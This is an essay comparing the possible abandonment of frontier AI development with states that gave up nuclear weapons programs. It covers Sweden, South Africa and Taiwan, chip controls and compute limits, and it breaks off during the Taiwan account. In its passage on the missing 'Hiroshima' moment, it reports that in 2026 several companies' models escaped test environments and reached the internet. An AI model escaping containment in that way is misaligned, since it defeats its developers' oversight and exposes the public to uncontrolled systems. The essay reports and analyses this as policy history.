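# Could frontier AI development be abandoned the way nuclear weapons programs were?

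## What it means to give up a program, and why AI is compared with nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapons program is a government's effort to acquire atomic bombs and the means to use them. Nine states have the bomb today. Several others, including Sweden, South Africa, Taiwan and Libya, began weapons work and later gave it up. Frontier AI development means training the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time, and then their successors. A small number of companies do it, most of them in the United States and China. Many people who fear where this work is heading compare it with the bomb, and some take hope from the states that gave up their programs. They reason that if governments could give up the most destructive weapon ever made, perhaps the developers of frontier AI could stop too.

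Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what made those governments give up their programs, and on whether anything similar would work on an AI developer. The question matters in practice because the United States already limits the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Such limits might one day lead a country to forgo frontier AI, or they might only delay its development.

### Abandonment, delay, pause and exit

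An actor abandons a program when it stops the work, gives up the means to continue, and does not restart for years. Scholars of nuclear weapons also call this rollback or reversal. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear warheads and then dismantled them. Giving up the means matters as much as the other two conditions, because a government that stops its bomb work but keeps the plant, the material and the engineers can resume roughly where it left off.

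Delay means reaching the same goal later. Pakistan, for example, built the bomb even though other governments put obstacles in its way. Its former prime minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had talked of eating "grass or leaves" to get it, and Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation* borrows the phrase to say that any country willing to endure that much would succeed "with time and luck".

A pause is a halt that the actor intends to end, like the training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. An exit is a company's decision to stop training frontier models while others continue, as the Chinese company 01.AI did. Even a permanent exit can change very little outside the company, because its rivals keep training and may well hire its staff.

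Outsiders can find it hard to tell at the time whether a program has been paused, delayed or abandoned. A pause that never ends becomes abandonment, and a program that seemed abandoned may turn out to have been delayed. The definition of abandonment therefore requires that years have passed, though nobody can say exactly how many.

### What each kind of program needs

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, a weapon design and a means of delivery, usually a missile or an aircraft. Fissile material is material whose atoms can split in a fast, self-sustaining chain reaction. Only two kinds matter in practice, enriched uranium and plutonium. Centrifuges can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% in nature to about 90% in a typical weapon. Chemical plants can extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. The weapon design has to bring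 the material together quickly enough for the reaction to run before the device blows itself apart.

Fissile material has given outsiders the most leverage of the three. Nobody can make a bomb without it, few states can produce it, and the plants that make it are large. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call such an input "excludable", meaning that those who have it can keep it from others.

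Frontier AI development needs specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, data, skilled staff and money. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text and other data, which usually takes more computing power than any other step in building a large model, and then train it further for particular tasks. Computing power, known in the field as "compute", is the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies, and the American company Nvidia dominates chip design. According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute.

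The cost of frontier AI alone keeps most of the world from developing it. guywj and McBride's *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the frontier is out of reach even for Europe because of the capital, energy and research required. The number of developers depends on where one draws the line. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, and they describe an industry of tens of firms. In the summer of 2026, the former American diplomat Ivo Daalder wrote in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* of "two or three companies" building the most powerful systems. Both can be true, because a few companies lead the field and many more are a little way behind.

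The comparison with uranium is weaker for models behind the frontier. Klyman and Piliero point out that many models one generation behind the best are free to download, and little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. A trained model is a file, and someone who copies it does not need the chips used to train it. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. So a government that controls chips can control who trains a new frontier model, but it has much less control over who uses an existing one.

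### The bargain behind the nuclear order

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that states could have nuclear technology if they agreed not to make weapons with it, an idea that became known as "Atoms for Peace". The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, turned a version of that idea into law. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed states. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-armed states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the non-nuclear members' compliance through safeguards, a system of inspections and accounting meant to ensure that nuclear material stays in civilian use.

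The treaty contains no promise to defend anyone. A state that gave up the bomb and wanted protection had to get it elsewhere. It could seek a security guarantee, in which a stronger state promises to defend it, or a much weaker security assurance, in which other states promise only to respect its borders and not to attack it.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them now, but a September 2026 critique in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian, disputes how much of the credit belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were all determined enough to get the bomb, and China and France joined the treaty only in 1992. Where states did stop pursuing the bomb, the critique finds that superpower pressure, or simply the expense, often did more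 than international institutions. More recently, the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

How many states gave up? The *Foreign Affairs* critique names ten whose programs ended, and gives a cause for each:

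| States | What ended the program, on the critique's account |
|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | American pressure, together with alliance protection and market access |
| Iraq, Syria | Israeli air strikes |
| Libya | Long American and British pressure |
| Sweden, Switzerland | Cost |
| Argentina, Brazil | Democratic transitions that turned foreign policy towards regional cooperation |
| South Africa | The end of apartheid and the change of priorities that came with it |

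The count of ten depends on how abandonment is defined. A strict definition would exclude Iraq and Syria, which lost facilities to bombing rather than choosing to stop, and leave eight. Adding Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up Soviet warheads they had inherited, brings the eight to eleven. The total is higher still if it includes governments that only studied the option or slowed their work. Anyone who cites the number of abandoned programs as grounds for hope about AI should say which definition they are using, because a government that looked into a technology and lost interest is much weaker evidence than one that had it and gave it up.

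Most countries never began a nuclear weapons program, and they hardly figure in such lists. According to Asterisk, there are few nuclear states because the vast majority of countries weighed the costs and benefits, decided against the bomb, and stuck with the decision. This is mixed evidence on whether AI development could be abandoned. It suggests that restraint is more common than the history of crises would imply, but these countries had no program to give up.

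### Who makes the comparison, and who rejects it

The heads of AI companies often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and has compared the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an international AI body.

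American officials use the same history for the opposite purpose. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb, to race to advanced AI. In 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), which collects these examples, judges that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over all others. It prevailed partly because it suits both people who want to slow down and people who want to win.

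The most systematic academic account of the comparison is Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz found 43 studies that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She agrees that the two technologies differ greatly, but argues that most uses of the comparison remain valid despite the differences. It provides a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, as well as warnings such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which Moscow rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. It also makes radical plans easier to discuss now, because statesmen once took such a plan seriously. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a way of thinking, but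 a weaker defence of using it to forecast that AI developers will give up because some nuclear states did. Her four problem areas also don't include ending programs already under way.

In an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, the American defence technology specialists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn say they think the comparison is misleading, for three reasons. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters to geopolitics mainly as a weapon. No input to AI is as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers get chips past export controls and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. And even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They conclude that export controls provide time before competitors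 catch up, and that the policy question is how to use it.

The second of these reasons is the most open to dispute. Chips are harder to keep from other countries than plutonium, but Pakistan and North Korea got fissile material too, so the difference is one of degree. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* makes a similar reply to another common objection, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. It points out that most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line lay, and that governments negotiated the line because physics did not settle it. The reply is persuasive, since the same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. Still, negotiators could at least bargain over something measurable, such as the level of enrichment. The *Foreign Affairs* critique and LaRoche and Panda's podcast episode,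 *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), both treat nuclear history as a starting point but not a template. LaRoche and Panda add that governing AI at home is more urgent.

### Four differences that bear on giving up

Of all the differences in this literature, four bear directly on whether an actor would stop.

Commercial use is probably the most important difference between frontier AI and nuclear weapons. Sweden could give up its nuclear weapons program and keep its reactors. A country or company that gives up frontier AI loses a product with customers in nearly every industry, and nobody has yet found a way to give up only the dangerous part. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps researchers design new drugs but might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

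Governments built nuclear weapons and gave them up, so one cabinet could end a program. Private firms build frontier AI under commercial pressure, and a firm that stops does not bind its competitors. A government could order all of its firms to stop, but that is a bigger step than closing one state laboratory, and the firms and their investors would fight it. Daalder thinks it is absurd on its face to let private firms build frontier AI, since no government allows a private company to own a nuclear weapon.

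AI also has no counterpart to the NPT. Hatz reports an argument from the literature that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The fear that followed Hiroshima also helped. In 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and reached the internet. The *Foreign Affairs* critique doubts that these events can have an effect like Hiroshima's, because they caused no large-scale harm and are remote from most people's lives. Daalder treats the same disclosures as the moment when reality caught up with theory. So far the critique seems closer to right about public opinion, however serious the danger itself may be.

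Finally, no one offers a credible guarantee to countries that give up frontier AI. South Korea and Taiwan could weigh nuclear weapons against American protection. A country giving up frontier AI would presumably want a promise of lasting access to someone else's models, or of protection against what those models can do, but nothing as strong as a military alliance backs such a promise today.

### A rough test

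One inequality helps to keep the cases comparable. It is a homemade simplification, and no published model stands behind it. An actor continues its program as long as

V(L) − C > S

L is the lag, or how many months the actor's best model (or weapons work) trails the leader's. V(L) is what a program that far behind is worth to the actor. C is the cost of continuing from now, excluding money already spent. S is the value of the substitute, which is whatever the actor would get that makes its own program less necessary: protection, access to someone else's technology, or a better business. Each term is the actor's own estimate, so a promise the actor does not believe adds almost nothing to S.

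As an invented example, suppose a program with no lag is worth 100, loses 2 for every month of lag, and costs 30, while the substitute is worth 20. Continuing nets 70, which is 50 more than the substitute. If chip controls push the lag to 12 months and the cost to 45, the program is worth 76, or 31 after costs. That still beats the substitute, so the controls delay the program but don't end it. The actor would abandon it if the controls pushed the lag to 18 months, where the program would net 19, or if the controls stayed the same and somebody raised the value of the substitute to 35.

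| Tool | Term it moves | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, or export controls on nuclear technology | Raise L and C | May also lower S, if they cut off access to foreign technology |
| Threats of sanctions or lost military aid | Raise C | Work only on an actor with something to lose |
| Security guarantees, or promises of access | Raise S | Count only as far as the actor believes them |
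| A treaty that restrains rivals | Changes V | May raise V for a cheat |

If Horowitz and Kahn are right that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, then V(L) hardly falls with lag for nuclear weapons, and making a determined state wait twenty years does little to change its mind. For AI, V does fall with lag, which gives chip controls leverage that nuclear export controls lacked. But it falls gradually, and a model a year behind the best may still run a bank's software or an army's logistics. If instead the first company to reach some far more capable system gained a permanent lead, which Horowitz and Kahn consider possible but unproven, V might collapse for everyone else. Even then, a laggard would stop only if it were sure it had lost.

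Chip controls have a second weakness that the NPT did not share. Members of the NPT gave up the bomb and got reactors, so the same treaty restricted weapons programs and raised S. Chip controls that also block remote use of foreign chips and models lower S, because they make the substitute worse just when the controlling government wants it to look attractive. Some proposals try to pair restrictions with benefits again. Hatz describes one called "Chips for Peace", after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to those who stay outside. Open models complicate this further, because a free model close to the frontier raises S for everybody, and many countries and companies might decide they need no program of their own.

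A treaty has the least predictable effect. A state wants the bomb largely because its rivals have it or might get it, so a treaty that credibly keeps rivals from the bomb lowers V. With AI, the part of V that comes from fear of rivals would also fall. But the commercial part could rise, since a developer that kept training after the others stopped would have the market to itself. How far a treaty lowers V therefore depends on how sure each party is that the others have stopped.

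The inequality assumes that each actor is a single decision-maker, which is inaccurate for a government and even less accurate for a whole industry. A company's V is mostly revenue, while a government's includes security, prestige and the wish not to depend on other countries. So a firm can leave the frontier because continuing is no longer worthwhile for it, while its government still considers the work worthwhile and pays another firm to continue.

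## Sweden and South Africa: weapons given up when they lost their purpose

Sweden and South Africa both ended their nuclear weapons programs without having lost a war or a factory. Sweden had spent about twenty years preparing to build a bomb, and South Africa had built six. Leaders in both countries came to think the weapon was worth less than they had believed, so V in the inequality fell. Both countries also kept their civilian nuclear industries, which may matter more for the comparison with AI than the decision to stop.

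### Sweden, 1945 to 1972

Sweden belonged to no alliance and lay just across the Baltic from the Soviet Union. Weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, its military leaders asked the new National Defence Research Agency, known by its Swedish initials as FOA, to report on how the country might use atomic weapons. In 1947 the state and 24 private companies founded AB Atomenergi to develop civilian nuclear power. Two years later the two organizations divided the work. FOA took charge of the weapon, and Atomenergi was to build reactors and a plant for extracting plutonium.

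The historian Thomas Jonter, in *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, describes how planners designed the civilian program so that it could also serve the military if parliament ever wanted a bomb. They chose reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier kind of hydrogen. These reactors run on natural uranium, and Sweden had its own deposits of it, so the country would not need enriched uranium from the United States, which was then very reluctant to supply it. The reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which is weapons-grade if operators change the fuel often, and they still generate some electricity when run this way. If the fuel stays in for a long time, as it would to generate electricity cheaply, other isotopes build up and make the plutonium less suitable for bombs.

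By 1955 FOA's scientists had concluded that Sweden could make a bomb once it had the plutonium. In *Sweden and the Bomb*, Jonter (2001) argues that Sweden first had the capacity to begin in that year, two years earlier than the international literature had assumed. FOA planned for 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading army.

The public heard little of this until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called for Swedish nuclear weapons in a published report. The Conservatives supported the idea. The governing Social Democrats split, and their women's federation, under Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent of the bomb. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had studied physics and at first wanted the weapon. According to Jonter's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019), he held his party together by putting the decision off. In 1958 his government outlined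 two research programs, a device program to prepare for making bombs and a protection program to study how to defend the country against them. Parliament chose the protection program that July and left open whether Sweden would build the bomb. The postponement suited both sides because opponents could keep campaigning and supporters could keep preparing.

Sweden did prepare. In 1960 a government directive forbade FOA to do research that would supply technical or economic data for making nuclear weapons. That spring and summer Atomenergi, at FOA's request, finished detailed reports on producing weapons-grade plutonium, including costs and staffing. Two years later the government dropped the ban from its directives. A government investigator, Olof Forssberg, later found that FOA had always kept within its limits. Jonter concludes that FOA exceeded them on at least a few occasions and that the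 government must have known. His reading is more convincing, because it is hard to see how a costed plan for a plutonium factory would not count as data for making weapons.

Sweden's program wound down gradually. In 1965 the military leadership stopped asking for bombs and asked only for money to keep the option open. The following year FOA requested 6 million kronor for extended preparations, but the government granted only half that amount, and for other research. In Jonter's view, that refusal ended the weapons plans in practice. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, and the remaining weapons-related work ended around 1972.

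Jonter (2010) judges in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. But it still lacked a secure supply of heavy water and a reprocessing plant, which planners had expected to take four years to build. FOA handled only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in its history, and its planners had counted on 9 or 10 kilograms for each bomb.

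### Why Sweden stopped

The *Foreign Affairs* critique attributes Sweden's decision to cost, but Sweden's own figures suggest that cost was not the only reason. In 1962 a military study group estimated that 100 weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and on what would carry the bombs. Spread over 1965 to 1975, this came to about 5% of the defence budget, and the group thought the country could afford it without serious cuts to other weapons. Later estimates changed little, at 2.2 billion in 1963 and 1.95 billion in 1965, while support for the bomb collapsed.

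Sweden had always planned to get its plutonium as a by-product of generating electricity, so that the civilian program would share the cost. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who agreed not to use it for weapons and to accept inspections. Fuel for light-water reactors became so cheap that the Swedish power industry lost interest in reactors using natural uranium and heavy water. Even Marviken, the reactor that the 1962 study group had picked to make plutonium, was now to start up on American fuel, with American inspectors. From 1965 the civilian program took no account of military needs, and anyone who still wanted a bomb would have to ask parliament for a purely military reactor.

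Swedish officials suspected that the United States was dumping uranium to keep Sweden from building nuclear weapons. In 1963 Glenn Seaborg, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, assured a Swedish scientist that the sales had no political motive. Jonter has no doubt that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was one of the American aims.

Support was also falling within Sweden. In 1957, 40% of Swedes wanted the bomb and 36% opposed it, and by 1965 the figures were 17% and 69%. The army and navy expected the air force to take most of the nuclear money, while the air force feared that the bomb would leave too little for its new fighter aircraft. Officers also came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden anyway. In 1960 the American National Security Council resolved to be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told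 the Swedes. Even so, the belief made it easier for the armed forces and the Conservatives to give up on the bomb.

Jonter credits a combination of causes, but doubts that Sweden would have reversed course without Erlander, who told his foreign minister in 1961 that the bomb would make the country less safe. The order of events supports him on the politics, since most of the change in opinion came before the 1966 refusal. The treaty came after it, when Sweden had already decided not to have the bomb. But the cheap fuel probably deserves more weight than it usually gets. As long as civilian reactors could make bomb material, Sweden could have drifted towards a weapon without a clear decision. Once they couldn't, a government that wanted the bomb would have had to say so publicly to voters who opposed it.

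### South Africa's six bombs

The fullest account of the South African program is Stumpf (1995). Stumpf ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, so he knew the details but also had an interest in presenting the program as modest and its end as orderly.

South Africa mined uranium and in 1971 began building a pilot plant to enrich it. That year a minister also approved research into nuclear explosives for mining and construction, an idea the United States was pursuing too. Sources disagree about when this became a weapons program. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that American intelligence dated the change to 1973, and F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the program, dated it to 1974. Stumpf says the purpose officially changed only in about 1977.

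In August 1977 foreign governments discovered a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and South Africa abandoned it under pressure. The UN Security Council still imposed an arms embargo that November, according to the Nuclear Museum. The next year the government adopted a three-step strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States or other powers, and if they still did not step in, it would announce the weapon or test one. The government never went past the first step. The bombs were meant to get the West's attention, and Stumpf insists that nobody planned to use them in battle.

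South Africa's bombs were simple devices that fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. In 1985 the government capped the number at seven, of which it finished six. Stumpf puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million, over ten years. An industrial country would not give up a program that cheap for lack of money.

De Klerk took office in September 1989 and ordered a study of how to dismantle the arsenal. He approved the plan in principle that November. The pilot plant closed in February 1990. Work on taking the bombs apart began in July and was essentially complete a year later. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, becoming what the Carnegie Endowment (2004) calls the first nation to develop and possess nuclear weapons and then renounce them. The government kept the arsenal and its dismantling secret until 24 March 1993, when de Klerk told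 parliament.

The IAEA, which had been checking the country's declared stocks since November 1991, then had to establish that not enough uranium was missing to make a bomb. The uranium-235 that went into the plant should have equaled what came out, plus losses. But some 270 cylinders of waste uranium held far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did, and the plant's staff had never measured them accurately because the contents were worth so little. A small error in the figure for the waste could therefore hide a large error in the figure for the bomb material. Inspectors spent 21 months comparing the declared amounts with the plant's operating records before the agency accepted the account in September 1993. They also checked that the bomb parts were gone and watched the destruction of the test shafts.

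According to South African History Online, the South African government destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about its nuclear weapons program, which has left gaps in the historical record.

### Why South Africa stopped

The usual explanation is that the threat went away. Cuba had sent troops to neighbouring Angola from 1975, as many as 50,000 at the peak, and South Africa's leaders saw them as a Soviet proxy army. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, attributes the disarmament to the Cuban departure, Namibia's independence and the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The dissolution cannot have been a cause, because it came in December 1991, after South Africa had taken its bombs apart. The Soviet retreat of 1989, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive stresses, fits the dates better. The bombs' only purpose was to bring in the West against a Soviet-backed attack, so they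 had little use when no such attack was coming.

Isolation is harder to assess as a cause, because it first pushed South Africa towards nuclear self-sufficiency and later gave it a reason to join the NPT. In 1976 the United States refused to deliver fuel for a South African research reactor that was under international inspection, and kept the money South Africa had already paid. A 1978 US law then blocked delivery of enriched uranium that South Africa had bought for its Koeberg power station. Stumpf thinks pressure became counterproductive with these cut-offs. South Africa went on to enrich its own uranium for both reactors, and the Americans lost the little leverage they had. By the late 1980s, though, NPT membership offered a way back into normal trade and diplomacy, because political reform at home had made other governments willing to accept the country. Stumpf says that joining without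 reform would have been worthless.

Sweden, by contrast, bought cheap uranium from the United States with conditions attached, and its civilian program came to depend on a supplier that opposed the bomb. The two countries also differed in other ways, above all South Africa's apartheid and border war, so the comparison can't prove that generous supply works better than denial. But it does suggest that a country denied supplies will often make its own if it can, which is a plausible worry about chip controls.

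The third explanation is that the white minority government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* notes de Klerk's denial but doubts that all his security officials shared his reasoning. The haste and the shredded documents fit this explanation. But the uranium from the bombs stayed in the country. It went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation, and an ANC government inherited it, under inspection. A government whose main aim was to keep bomb material from its successor would presumably have tried to ship it abroad. South Africa probably gave up the bomb because the threat was fading, and it may have moved so fast because the handover was approaching.

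### The line between bomb and reactor

Sweden and South Africa kept civilian nuclear power after ending their weapons programs. Sweden still gets about 30% of its electricity from reactors, and South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant is still running. An AI developer asked to stop frontier development would want to know whether it could keep its ordinary business too.

The line between civilian and military nuclear work was much less obvious beforehand than it looks now. Sweden had designed its reactors to blur it. In South Africa, the same pilot plant enriched uranium to about 80% for the first bomb, to 45% for the research reactor and to 3.25% for test fuel for Koeberg. There is no physical gap between these uses, since enriching natural uranium to 3.25% takes more than half of the work needed to make weapons-grade material.

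The Koeberg power station runs on uranium enriched to 3.25% and would gain nothing from 80%, so South Africa could stop enriching to high levels without losing any civilian product. A larger enrichment plant went on making fuel for Koeberg until March 1995, when it closed because it could not compete in an oversupplied market. Inspectors can also measure enrichment, so others can check a government's promise to stay below a set level. In Sweden, the choice of fuel also limited weapons work. Once Sweden had chosen American uranium for the Marviken reactor's first load, the inspectors who came with it would have made secret bomb-making very difficult.

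Sweden's attempt to separate permitted research from prohibited research went much worse. Parliament allowed work on protection and ruled out work on weapons, but learning how to survive a bomb requires learning how bombs work. The government itself said it could not separate the two cleanly, and FOA used the overlap.

### Does frontier AI have such a line?

To find a software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider break into a computer system, a model has to read code, work out what the programmer intended and notice where the program can do something else. Fixing bugs for a paying customer takes the same work, and a bank that wants to repair a flaw must first find it, just as a thief must. The coding ability that earns a developer its revenue therefore contains most of the dangerous ability, and removing one would damage the other. Uranium enrichment was different because no civilian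 wanted the last stage, to weapons grade.

Other dangers may be easier to isolate, such as the nerve agents in Klyman and Piliero's example. A developer could leave the most dangerous chemistry and biology out of a general model's training data, and most customers would never notice. Drug companies would, but they could perhaps use a separate system under tighter control. Roughly isolating the dangerous knowledge therefore looks possible for poisons and pathogens, though a capable model might still work out some of what its developer left out. It looks very doubtful for attacks on computers.

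Developers mostly restrict how a model is used instead of what it can do. They keep one model and train it to refuse harmful requests, or add filters that block them. This helps, and it may help a great deal when only the developer can run the model. But it resembles keeping weapons-grade uranium and promising to burn it in reactors, because the ability remains available to anyone who steals the model or gets around the refusals. Filters also have to guess at intentions, since a request to find weak points in software reads much the same whoever sends it.

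The Swedish and South African cases support RWTH Aachen's point that governments had to negotiate the line between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology. They also show how much physics helped, because civilian uses are at one end of a scale and the bomb is at the other. AI coding ability, by contrast, becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful.

### The reply: stop at a level

If nobody can cut the dangerous part out of a model, governments could limit how capable models may become. Some versions of this proposal, including one draft treaty, would measure the limit in training compute. People could keep using systems below the limit, including the chatbots and coding assistants they already have and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot write a computer program. Firms could go on building products around existing models.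 On this view, the AI industry could do without frontier development, as Sweden's nuclear power industry did without the bomb.

This is the best answer to the problem of separation, and it considerably weakens the claim that stopping means giving up AI. Customers could go on buying most of what they buy today. A limit would be harder on frontier developers, because they sell their model's advantage over the next best one, which may be free. Followers would catch up, and that advantage would shrink towards nothing.

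Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 a year, spends 25 on serving customers and 60 on developing the next model, and makes a profit of 15. If a limit on all developers cuts its development spending to 10, its profit first rises to 65. Then rivals reach the same level and prices fall. When its revenue has dropped to 50, its profit is back to 15, and at 35 it makes no profit.

| | Revenue | Serving customers | Developing models | Profit |
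|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 100 | 25 | 60 | 15 |
| Just after | 100 | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| Rivals catch up | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Price war | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

A limit on every developer need not ruin any one of them quickly, and a developer might even prefer the first few years under it. But it would lose the prospect of growth, which its investors have already paid for. It could move some of its chips from training to serving customers, but if it had bought them to build ever larger models, it would have too many. A firm that stopped alone would do far worse, because its customers could leave for a competitor's better model.

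A compute limit would also have gaps. Compute is a loose measure of what a model can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount, and a developer can keep training a permitted model for particular tasks. Somebody would have to decide which research improves a product and which pushes towards the next frontier. Sweden's protection program is an example of how that might go wrong when the people policing the boundary would rather keep their options open. Safety work has the same problem, because testers have to get a model to try to break into a system to learn whether it can, and the methods that bring out its best performance would also help an attacker.

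The limit would do nothing about dangerous abilities that models below it already have. South Africa could melt down its bombs, but no government could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

South Africa's bomb had only one purpose, which disappeared when the threat on the border faded. Sweden's air force could compare the bomb with a new fighter and prefer the fighter. AI companies, however, would still earn money from better models even if the rivalry between the United States and China ended. A developer would need some other reason to stop, most obviously a rule that also stopped its competitors.

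## Taiwan and Ukraine: giving up nuclear weapons in return for protection

Taiwan and Ukraine gave up the bomb while they still faced the danger that made it attractive, unlike Sweden and South Africa, whose leaders had stopped seeing much use for it. China claimed Taiwan as its own, and Ukraine had a much stronger neighbour that had ruled it until 1991. Other governments pressed both to stop and offered a substitute, whose value is S in the inequality. Taiwan depended on a single ally that could withdraw what it offered. Ukraine received fuel, money and a written promise, and one of the signatories later invaded.

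### Taiwan's program, 1964 to 1988

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Two years later Chiang Kai-shek, whose government had fled to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, started a secret project to lay the groundwork for a Taiwanese bomb, according to Cheung's CNN report *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. The defence ministry's Chungshan institute proposed a reactor, a heavy-water plant and a plutonium separation plant. The project went ahead even though the physicist Wu Ta-you, who advised Chiang, thought the proposal unsound for a country that could not yet support ordinary scientific education, as he recalled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Footnote to the History of Our Country’s Nuclear Energy Policies*.

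The Taipei Times (1999) reports that the United States refused to help Taiwan, that Japan "reacted negatively", and that the United States issued a caution in 1967 when Taiwan tried to buy a heavy-water reactor from the German company Siemens. Taiwan then bought a research reactor from Canada. India used the same model to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

In a 1972 estimate, since declassified, the CIA judged that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but that Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978 (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). CIA analysts thought Taiwan wanted to be able to build and test a bomb, but doubted it would test or stockpile one, because it depended too heavily on the United States to take that risk. The forecast was good, as Taiwan spent the next fifteen years trying to get close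 to a bomb without visibly having one.

Taiwan still lacked a way to extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. American officials caught it looking for one several times, and each time its leaders promised to stop.

| Year | What the Americans found | What Taiwan promised or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with French and Belgian firms about a reprocessing plant | Said it had dropped the idea |
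| 1976 | A secret effort to buy reprocessing technology | Promised to do no reprocessing work |
| 1977 | Contact with a Dutch firm, and an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that inspectors did not monitor | Halted the reactor, closed a laboratory, redirected its research |
| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment | Denied any intention of making nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | A secret plutonium plant under construction | Closed the reactor and let American specialists dismantle the plant |

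In 1977 Washington demanded that Taiwan stop all work on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water, hand over its plutonium, and avoid any activity that the United States judged useful for a nuclear explosive. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) recounts that the State Department even drafted the reply it wanted from the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Chiang Kai-shek. Chiang accepted the main terms that April. Most of the reactor's staff heard only that it had stopped for routine maintenance. When the Americans raised new suspicions in 1978, Chiang, by then president, complained that they were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

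The reactor later restarted under stricter conditions, and weapons work resumed. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of its book on the subject. Taiwan's military believed it could hold out for about that long against a Chinese attack. A test on a small island would have exposed the program, so the scientists relied on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. They planned to hide the bomb in a modified fuel tank under an attack aircraft.

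Colonel Chang Hsien-yi was in charge of the computer codes that simulated the explosions. He feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke a war with China, whose leader, Deng Xiaoping, had threatened to use force if Taiwan acquired one. By Cheung's account, Chang began talking to the CIA in 1980 and became an informant in 1984. But Chang told the Taipei Times, in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, that the agency first contacted him in 1982. He met his case officer every few months in safehouses around Taipei and photographed documents.

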